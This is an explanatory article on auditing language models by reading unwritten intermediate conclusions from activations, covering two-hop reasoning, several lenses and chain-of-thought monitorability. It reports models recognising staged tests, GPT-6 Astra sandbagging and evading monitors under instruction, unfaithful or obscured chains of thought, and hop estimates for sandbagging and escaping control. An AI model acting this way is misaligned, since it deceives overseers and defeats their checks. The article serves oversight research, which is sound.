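# Reading a Language Model's Unwritten Intermediate Conclusions as a Way to Audit It

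## What is an unverbalized intermediate conclusion, and why would an auditor want to read it?

A language model that receives the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" continues it with "8". To do this, the model would seem to need to first identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that "spider" can be read from the internal state of their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through the computation.

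An unverbalized intermediate conclusion (below, an unverbalized intermediate) is a result that a model represents on the way to its output but does not write. "Conclusion" here means that the numbers inside the model carry a definite piece of information that the text leaves out. The term implies nothing about experience. Researchers can now read some of these intermediates, but it is harder to determine whether an auditor can rely on the readings.

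### Where the spider is

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. A series of layers updates this vector. Each layer reads from it, draws in information from earlier positions, and adds its own result. The vector starts out holding little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer it holds what the model needs to predict the next one. The output layer, or unembedding, multiplies this final vector by a fixed matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model uses these scores to select the next token.

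A forward pass is one run through the stack, from bottom to top, and it produces one new token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. In the example, a single pass produces "8", so whatever the model computes about spiders, it computes within that pass.

The model could also have written the step down. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is text in which they work towards an answer before giving it. Each token becomes input to later passes. If the model had first written that the animal is a spider, anyone could read that intermediate conclusion in the text. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), also distinguishes this written scratchpad from concepts that are active only in the model's internals.

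The spider prompt is a two-hop question, which means that answering it requires chaining two facts. The entity that links the two facts is called the bridge entity. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the facts are that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, so the bridge entity is Texas.

### What an auditor can see

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes several kinds of oversight in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026). Auditors examine a model for worrying propensities before deployment, monitoring happens while the model is in use, and investigation comes after something has gone wrong. Reading activations could help with any of these, but auditing is the natural place to start because auditors can take their time and run the same prompt repeatedly.

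In a text-only audit, the auditor sees prompts, answers, the actions a model takes through software tools and, if the developer shares it, the chain of thought. For the spider prompt, that is one sentence and the digit 8. The auditor can ask which animal the model had in mind. The reply will probably be "spider", but it comes from new forward passes, in which the model may just be solving the riddle again. An auditor who also has the activations can examine the pass that produced the 8.

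An intermediate conclusion is worth looking for because it is a specific claim about what the model concluded at a particular point. "This model is untrustworthy" is hard to check, but an experimenter can try to disprove a claim like "While reading this sentence, the model identified the animal as a spider."

Suppose a model faces a staged scenario in which it could blackmail somebody, and it declines. If it silently concluded "this is a test", its restraint is much weaker evidence of how it would act when the stakes were real. In a scenario of this kind, Anthropic found the words "fake" and "fictional" in Sonnet 4.5's activations before the model had written anything. An auditor who had only the transcript would see good behaviour but couldn't tell whether the model had concluded that it was being tested.

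### Represented, used, reportable

Finding "fake" in an activation is evidence that the concept was there. It doesn't show that the model acted on the concept, or that the model knew and could have told us. Each of those claims needs its own evidence.

An intermediate is *represented* if the activations carry it in some form. Finding it with a tool, such as one that turns an activation into a ranked list of words (a readout), is evidence only that it is represented. The intermediate is *used* if the model's output depends on it. Showing this requires an intervention, in which an experimenter changes the intermediate during the run and checks whether the output changes to match. An intermediate is *reportable* if the model can put it into words when asked.

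A representation can appear in a readout even when the model isn't relying on it for the task, as an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations* shows. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and set it various tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates whatever the task. They then swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French. When asked to name a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Something in the model must still have been tracking the language, but the model wasn't relying on the representation that the tool had found. An auditor who saw "Spanish" in the readout during the continuation task and inferred that this representation kept the model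 writing Spanish would have been wrong.

The opposite case, in which the model uses a conclusion that the readout does not show, is more awkward for auditors. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break each new line at about the right column, which requires keeping some track of how many characters the line holds. No number appeared in the readout while it did this. When asked for the count on the same passage, the model answered 46, and number words appeared in the readout at twenty positions in the prompt. Replacing internal values in the forties with values in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same replacement had not moved the line breaks in the earlier task. Auditors who relied on the readout during the line-breaking task would have wrongly concluded that the model was not counting.

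To test reportability, the researchers told the model that somebody might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. While the model was reading the question, they inserted the direction for a single word, such as "lightning". In most trials the model named the planted word. The word appeared only where the model had to say what it had detected. The model did not need the word to solve anything, which shows that a model can report a concept it has no other use for.

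None of this guarantees that a model will report what it is able to report. A model can leave out something that plainly affected its answer, and the evidence for this comes from written reasoning.

### Why researchers practise on two-hop facts

Much of the research uses questions about spiders and state capitals, rather than cases that matter to an auditor, such as "this is a test", because researchers can check the tool's output against a known answer. Whoever writes a two-hop question knows the bridge entity in advance. Because the bridge entity is in neither the prompt nor the answer, a tool that returns it cannot be echoing the text. Researchers can also predict how an intervention should change the model's answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model should change it to 6, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. Two-hop questions are also easy to write, so researchers can report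 a success rate over dozens of them instead of a handful of striking examples.

The intervention matters because a correct answer does not prove that the model took the intermediate step. The model might have learned to associate webs and legs directly with the number eight, without ever representing a spider.

An auditor of a real model lacks these conveniences. The auditor has no list of correct intermediates, and a model's suspicion that it is being tested has no single name. It might appear as "fake", "fictional" or "scenario", or it might not fit into one word at all. Finding Texas is an easy test, so failing it would disqualify a tool, but passing it does not show that the tool can find the suspicion.

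### Why not just read the chain of thought?

Modern models write out a lot of reasoning, and reading it is far easier than decoding vectors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the case for relying on this written reasoning, and of the doubts about doing so. The position paper, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, gives two reasons why incriminating reasoning might show up in the text.

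Language models write out their reasoning partly from necessity and partly from propensity. In the standard architecture, information passes from lower layers to higher ones, and a model can return a result from near the top to the bottom only by writing it as a token and reading it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they could do without it.

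Necessity is the stronger of the two, but it only forces a model to write out long reasoning. A model can take two reasoning steps in one forward pass, as in the spider example, and it can probably notice that a scenario looks staged in one pass too. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning takes place in activations, and that fewer tasks will force models to write as they manage more complex reasoning there. They call the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile, since training that rewards a chain of thought for looking good could make it less faithful, and new architectures could let models reason at length in vectors.

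A little over a year later, some of this had started to happen. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

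OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which nobody asked Astra to hide anything. A second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. Astra did worse than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes this mostly to shorter and less informative chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, and to a reduced propensity and necessity to verbalize, the two supports that Korbak and colleagues had named. The gap mostly closed where Astra wrote more, but it persisted in two test environments. In those, a planted change shifted Astra's answers while Astra's chain of thought contained a rationale that looked independent of the change.

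OpenAI also measured how well models can shape their chain of thought on instruction, for example by avoiding certain words. In March 2026 it published a study titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But for chains of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra now complies 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example from the system card, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its chain of thought describes sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, yet its answer was correct, so whatever it did to find the name, it did in its activations.

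OpenAI acknowledges that these results have limits. The most alarming results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. When a task requires written reasoning, Astra does not seem able to hide that reasoning in innocent-looking text. It was also less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Written reasoning is still very useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argued that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

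However, showing a monitor the chain of thought does not always improve its accuracy. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of another's behaviour. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the figures deserve caution, but this pattern would appear if persuasive rationales in the chain of thought led the monitor to dismiss its suspicions.

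The same article describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment on hints that changed a model's answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Some researchers think this measure is too harsh, since a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. The chain of thought may therefore still be an honest record in some cases, but that doesn't help an auditor who needed to know about the hint.

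The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They regard their measures as imperfect proxies but still expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues drew on AISI's pre-deployment testing in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) and concluded that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

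Changes in model architecture could speed this up. Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers were alarmed that OpenAI's Astra uses a looped design, in which activations can go through the same layers more than once before the model writes a token. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the idea further, until models no longer write down any of their reasoning.

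All this strengthens the case for looking beyond the chain of thought, and OpenAI's safety overview calls for auditing techniques that do so. The system card mentions activation monitoring as one candidate. But needing such a method doesn't show that it works. Korbak and colleagues, who wanted interpretable models, judged in 2025 that turning interpretability research into reliable tools for overseeing AI agents would take further breakthroughs.

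## How much can models work out without writing it down?

The more a model can work out in its activations, the more an auditor misses by reading only its text. Researchers often measure this ability by asking the model two-hop questions, having it answer without writing any steps, and counting how often it is right.

As with the spider's legs, though, a right answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name often appeared near "United States" in the training text, the model could answer by association without identifying the year. It could also guess a likely country. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a test set to prevent both shortcuts. They excluded every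 question whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training, along with cases that a model could guess or answer from a partial match.

Without writing out the intermediate step, the best models tested still combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, such as France, but only 5% of the time when it was a year, such as 1984. The same models did far better when they could write the step out.

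### Testing with invented facts

It is very hard to be sure that two names never appeared together in a training corpus. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by making up 693 short chains of facts about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, which means they trained the finished models a little further.

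For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the general skill of combining facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. The researchers then tested the models on the two-hop questions for these 243 chains, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

All four models had learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers could also check how much probability the two open models, Llama and Qwen, gave to the right answer. It was about the same as the probability they gave to answers shuffled at random among the questions, so the models showed no tendency to favor the right answer.

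The order of the layers alone does not seem to explain this failure. Within one forward pass, the model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. But if training had stored the facts in layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. The researchers tried forcing the order by training the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but this didn't help. They also tried rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity at an intermediate layer. Llama learned to do this for the questions it was training on, but not for new ones.

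When both facts were in the same training document, however, Llama 3 8B scored above chance without written steps. It also did so without fine-tuning when the researchers put both facts in the prompt among ten unrelated chains. The same-document result is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than it looks because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a document containing both facts makes "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing". A model that had learned this association would answer correctly with no trace of Hay in its activations for an auditor to find.

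The clearest positive result came from questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Nothing in the original training data could link her to Martin Odersky, Scala's creator, so the model had to identify Scala first. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered the two-hop question about 20% of the time. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, that figure would have been near 64%, so it combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

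Balesni and colleagues suspect that models fail without a real fact because of a mismatch in how they store the bridge entity. A model learns "Hay" as something to output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but as something to look up when it learns where Hay was born. The form that works for the first purpose may not work for the second. Writing the name down avoids the problem because the model reads it back in as ordinary input. They admit that this doesn't explain why a real fact makes the difference in the mixed case.

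They caution that someone who had seen only the failures might decide that models can't reason without writing, and so trust written reasoning too much, while someone who had seen only the successes on real-world questions might overestimate the models. They recommend testing monitoring end to end by giving a model a realistic task with tools, having a second model read its chain of thought, and checking whether the second model catches misbehaviour.

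### Newer models and longer chains

Llama 3 8B is small and now old. Ryan Greenblatt returned to real facts and tested much stronger models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One of his questions is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Each fact is well known, but people have little reason to write the two down together. He also designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

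| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model Greenblatt tried scored at or near chance. The table's results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are with filler tokens, which are content-free text after the question (here, the numbers from 1 to 300). Without them, Gemini's two-hop score was 46%. Newer models did not always do better, since Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off the model's written reasoning. He steered it into answering directly and marked a response wrong if the service returned any reasoning. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned anyway and the service didn't return the text.

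Most of these questions have a number as an intermediate step. This makes them similar to the questions about years that the best models in Yang and colleagues' test could almost never answer, though the two sets are too different to compare directly.

Greenblatt also separated recalling facts from chaining them. He gave Opus 4.5 tables containing every fact it might need, and repeated the problem and the tables in the prompt. The model then answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly, and four-hop questions more than 75% of the time. This task is easier because the model only has to match strings, but the result suggests that recall is a large part of what limits hidden chains, and that an auditor should expect longer ones when the prompt contains the relevant facts.

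GPT-6 Astra can work out more without writing it down. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens every time. Several of the prompts are longer or shorter versions of the same chain, so they show where each model starts to fail. The shortest version asks for the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in that surname. Astra always got this right, and Sol got it right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only by its position on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70%. It was 62% when the question described the river only as the longest one through Ulm, and 20% when Einstein's birthplace replaced Ulm. Sol scored between 0% and 4% on these three longer versions.

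Subramani estimates that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol two or three. Subramani calls the exercise informal, and Astra may have answered some questions without taking every step. Even so, the questions get harder with each added hop, which looks more like reasoning than recall of memorised answers.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. The estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The paper also reports that AISI arrived at 30 minutes using maths problems alone. The same team had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and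 reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The estimate for Astra is uncertain because the tests are too easy for it. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. To get a usable curve, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that take 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. Without that assumption, the point estimate is 2.5 hours, with no upper bound. One commenter objected that nothing in the data supports the zeros, and that Astra might well succeed on half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The commenter would conclude only that Astra's horizon, if it has a meaningful one, is probably above 8 minutes.

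The ability is also uneven across tasks, which a single number doesn't show. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without error, and answered 89% of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. But it solved only 15% of the KenKen number puzzles and 31% of the sudoku. An auditor can't infer how much a model can do silently on one kind of problem from its performance on another.

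Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design caused the jump. Going through the same layers again would give the model a second chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers, and would let it carry forward much more information than a single written token holds. OpenAI credits a more capable model, an explanation Subramani finds too vague. Fortune reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues thought press coverage of the design had caused undue alarm. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, argues that reusing layers adds hidden computation much as making a model larger does, and doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. If he is right, auditors should expect hidden reasoning to grow with ordinary scaling, even if other companies don't adopt loops.

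### When the model writes but doesn't rely on it

All of these tests prevent the model from writing out its steps. In normal use it usually can, which raises the question of whether those steps affect its answer. The hint experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 showed that models often leave out something that changed their answer. A chain of thought can also include reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on.

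Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, propose a way to test for this, which they call the CoT Mediation Index. They run a model on a question twice, once with a chain of thought and once without. Then they go back to the run with the chain of thought, pick a layer, and overwrite the activations at the positions of the written reasoning with activations from the other run. If the answer depends on those positions, the model should now give the right answer a lower probability. They record the fall in log-probability, which can be called C. Overwriting activations can disrupt a model wherever it happens, so they repeat the procedure on the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the chain of thought, and record that fall as R. The index for the layer is then

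CMI = (C − R) / (C + R)

If C is 3 and R is 1, the index is 0.5. An index of 1 would mean that only the written reasoning mattered, and 0 means that it mattered no more than the rest of the text. The researchers set the index to zero when it is negative or when both falls are too small to distinguish from noise. They also set a minimum value for the denominator so that tiny falls can't produce a large index.

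They tested eleven fairly small open models on StrategyQA, a benchmark whose questions require unstated intermediate steps. Averaged over layers, the index was low for every model, with a high of 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was specially trained for reasoning, averaged 0.082, while the much larger phi-4 averaged 0.0065. Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the index was close to zero almost throughout. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it tended to be higher for problems that needed several arithmetic steps.

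A low score need not mean that the model bypassed its written reasoning. The model may read the chain of thought in its early layers and copy what it needs to other positions. Overwriting the original positions in a later layer would then have no effect, even though the answer depended on the text. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Averaging over layers also lowers the score of a model that relies heavily on its text in only a few layers. The results table has identical entries for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, including the number of layers, so at least one row may be a mistake. The contrast within GSM8K is more useful than the averages, because it fits the idea that models rely on written steps when a computation is too hard for them to do without writing it down.

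### How writing changes what the model has to hold

*Verbalizable Representations* examines the same idea by altering the model's activations. It uses the Jacobian lens, which associates each word in the vocabulary with a direction in the activations that makes the model more disposed to say that word. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and the J-space is the part of the activation that a small combination of them can express. To see what Sonnet 4.5 needs the J-space for, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at every token position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any words the model was about to write, because removing those would have blocked its answers as well as its reasoning.

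The normal model answered nearly all of 50 two-hop questions correctly, but it got almost none right when the removal was applied to the widest band of layers. Across fourteen tasks, Sonnet with the removal could still judge the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and choose between multiple-choice options about as well as before. But it did much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller, unmodified model, on tasks such as completing analogies, translating, summarising and writing sonnets.

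They also had Sonnet solve the GSM8K maths problems both with written steps and by answering directly. Performance held up much better with written steps. The researchers think this is because writing the steps down puts information in the text that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the text is a complete account. Removing ten directions leaves plenty of other activity in place, and a model could still use that activity to reach conclusions it doesn't write down.

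This is mostly good news for an auditor, because it supports Korbak and colleagues' argument that models need to write out long reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that models have difficulty evading a monitor when the task requires written reasoning.

### Where hidden steps matter most

OpenAI's tests of Astra are consistent with this. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag (deliberately underperform) on an evaluation without being caught, and it also evaded the monitors on some sabotage tasks. But OpenAI found no reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, so it infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

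Models could still do a good deal of harm within that limit. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging takes between zero and three hops, few enough for Astra, and probably its predecessor, to do without writing them down. Sandbagging that survives determined efforts to detect it would take more hops, and escaping from a company's control would take a great many. Nobody has broken these tasks down into steps, so these estimates are guesses, but their ordering is plausible.

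The conclusions that auditors worry about are also easier to reach, in one respect, than answers to airport trivia, because a model can decide that a scenario is a test mostly by combining clues already in its prompt. Balesni and colleagues note, in discussing their own experiments, that a model reasoning about how its evaluators will judge it may have most of the relevant facts in context or know them very well. Under those conditions, Llama 3 8B was able to combine invented facts, and Opus 4.5 followed three hops without a mistake. A model that performs poorly on obscure facts may therefore still be able to recognise an evaluation without writing that down.

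Hidden reasoning should matter least in long plans where each step depends on the one before. Neither Astra nor Sol, for example, could silently decode an enciphered sentence from one worked example. But a long task also gives a model many separate chances to reason briefly without writing anything down, as a commenter on the time-horizon post pointed out. An agent that writes out an honest-looking plan over several hours could still make a short unwritten judgement at each step, such as whether anyone is checking. Auditors have to measure how much reasoning can stay unwritten again for each new model, since a chain of reasoning that Sol needed to write down may fit in Astra's activations.

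## How can an intermediate be read from a model's activations?

At each layer and token position, the residual stream holds several thousand numbers. A concept such as "spider" is usually spread over many of them, and each number contributes to many concepts. Most reading tools therefore look for directions rather than single numbers. If the model has a direction for "spider", an auditor can compute its inner product with the activation by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. The inner product roughly measures how strongly the concept is present.

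Some tools can only check for a conclusion the auditor names beforehand. Others rank every token in the vocabulary or describe the activation in sentences. But a tool that needs little input from the auditor may do a lot of computation of its own, and the auditor can then mistake the tool's conclusion for the model's.

### Checking for a conclusion the auditor can name

A linear probe is a simple classifier for one concept. To build one for "this is a test", an auditor collects activations from prompts that the model should recognise as tests and from prompts that it should not. The auditor then fits a vector w and a number b so that w·h + b tends to be positive when the activation h comes from a test and negative otherwise. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the non-test group from that of the test group and uses the difference as w. Checking a new activation then takes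 almost no computation. The concept doesn't have to match any word, because the examples define it.

Those examples are also the main weakness, because a probe picks up whatever separates the two groups. If every staged prompt mentions an invented company, the probe may detect invented companies. A probe for Texas fitted on sentences about Texas might respond to the word "Dallas" in the prompt, in which case the auditor couldn't use it to determine whether the model went on to identify the state.

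The entity recall score needs only a name. Yang and colleagues defined it in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), which preceded their test set without shortcuts. For a bridge entity e and an activation h,

EntRec(e) = log softmax(W_U norm(h))[first token of e]

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer, W_U is the output layer's matrix, and softmax turns the layer's outputs into probabilities. The activation comes from the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the state containing Dallas". If "Texas" gets a probability of 2%, the score is log 0.02, or about −3.9.

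That score means little by itself, since common words tend to score higher whatever the prompt. An auditor can learn more by comparing prompts, for example by replacing Dallas with Boston and checking whether the score for Texas falls. The score also covers only the first token of a name. For New Mexico that may be just "New", which would also fit New York.

### Ranking the whole vocabulary

The same calculation works without a named target. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, computes

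softmax(W_U norm(h))

for every token and sorts the results. The list shows what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing. This is a reasonable approximation late in the model, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The logit lens needs no fitting, and each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

The approximation gets worse in earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the logit lens to Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". It showed results for layers 15 to 30 of the model's 34. In the earlier of these, the top tokens were continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. Later layers add information and also change how the model represents it, so a decoder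 made for the last layer can turn an early activation into gibberish.

The tuned lens tries to correct for this by fitting a translation for each layer. It computes softmax(W_U norm(A h + b)), and training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. That objective rewards skipping the intermediate step that an auditor wants to see. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they compared the tools on a question whose intermediate is Mars and whose answer is red. The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards (they number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth). "Mars" appeared at some layers, but ranked below guesses at the output.

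Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why this happens in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request. A map fitted by regression uses any correlation between an activation and the final layer. If activations that carry Mars usually lead to a final vector that carries "red", the map learns to turn one into the other. It then predicts what later layers will do with the activation, but the auditor wants to know what the activation contains now.

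### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the correlation with a measure of cause and effect. A change to the activation at one layer and token position travels through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and later ones. For very small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes this effect. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the final vector changes as the j-th number in the earlier vector changes.

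A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever the model is doing with the concept in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over many cases:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

The average runs over starting positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles the model's training data. Each layer gets its own J. The readout is then

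softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

For example, a toy model might have two numbers in its residual stream and two words in its vocabulary, with output directions (1, 0) for "legs" and (0, 1) for "spider". Partway through a question, its activation is h = (2, 0.5). If we ignore normalization, the logit lens takes the inner product of h with each output direction, which gives 2 for "legs" and 0.5 for "spider". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 82% for "legs" and 18% for "spider".

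Suppose the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. Then J h = (0.5, 2), and the J-lens gives 82% to "spider" and 18% to "legs". The first number represents "spider" at this layer, but the logit lens misreads it as "legs" because it uses the last layer's coordinates, where the first number represents "legs".

The swap can also be applied to the output directions. At this layer, the J-lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0), and its inner product with h is the score, 2. An auditor who suspects a particular word can therefore use its J-lens vector as a probe without collecting labelled examples. Experimenters use the same vectors to remove or exchange concepts during a run.

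On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens returned "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25, its list shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". Nanda suggests that the J-lens avoids the tuned lens's problem because it considers only tiny changes. For example, strongly activating the concept of basketball would set off associations and further steps in later layers, while a tiny push towards it has an effect that stays closer to the concept itself.

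### What the averaging leaves out

The average can also cancel real effects. Suppose a direction makes "spider" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the J-lens won't show it, even though the direction has an effect in every context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes more generally how the lens favours directions that combine a large average response with consistency across both later token positions and contexts. The lens is therefore less likely to show a conclusion that the model uses only in one narrow kind of situation.

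The same analysis shows that a direction selected this way may account for arbitrarily little or much of the variance in the activations. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than about 10% of the variance. A short list of J-lens words can't describe most of what the residual stream holds, although variance doesn't measure importance.

The J-lens also mixes words the model is about to write with concepts it may need later. Because it averages over future positions, it can pick up a word that the model is unlikely to write next but may well write soon. Nanda notes that most of its measured advantage over the logit lens comes from this averaging, since versions restricted to the current position did only mildly better than the logit lens. He adds that these measurements may understate the value of the restricted versions, which still seemed more readable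 than the logit lens in earlier layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) links the two kinds of content to different pairs of positions. The strongest effects lie either on the diagonal, where the source and target positions are the same, or along lines at a few particular positions. The paper proposes building the lens from only the strongest pairs, or leaving out the diagonal to try to keep only the concepts.

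The formula above computes the Jacobian up to the final layer, but Gurnee and colleagues' default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier. They found that including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because that layer specialises in adjusting the next-token prediction. Stopping earlier slightly improved the recovery of known intermediates. Nanda's team also stopped at the second-to-last layer, and an auditor fitting a new lens should probably try that first.

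Fitting a J-lens requires backward passes, which work from a model's output towards its input to calculate derivatives. Each prompt needs one pass for every number in the residual stream. With 5,000 numbers and 1,000 prompts, that would be five million passes, although many can run together. Fitting with far fewer prompts works nearly as well. On Sonnet, a J-lens fitted with ten prompts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. Nanda reports that fitting a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a very large open model, with four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 chips, and that the lens seemed to work reasonably well. For some open models, an auditor can skip fitting by downloading a fitted lens from the *Jacobian Lens* collection on Hugging Face.

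### How the lenses compare

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediates. The sets covered two-hop questions, prompts in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, planned rhymes, misspelled words, and short passages that evoke a concept without naming it. Every intermediate was a single-token word that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. They chose one token position in each prompt and counted an intermediate as recovered if it was among the top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for different values of k into one score, where 1 means the intermediate always ranked first.

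The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens scored lowest. The J-lens beat the logit lens by a modest margin on the two-hop questions and the evocative passages, and by a substantial margin on the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing from the passages and the rhymes, where the readout position was a full stop or a line break and the next token did not indicate the concept. In the two-hop set, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

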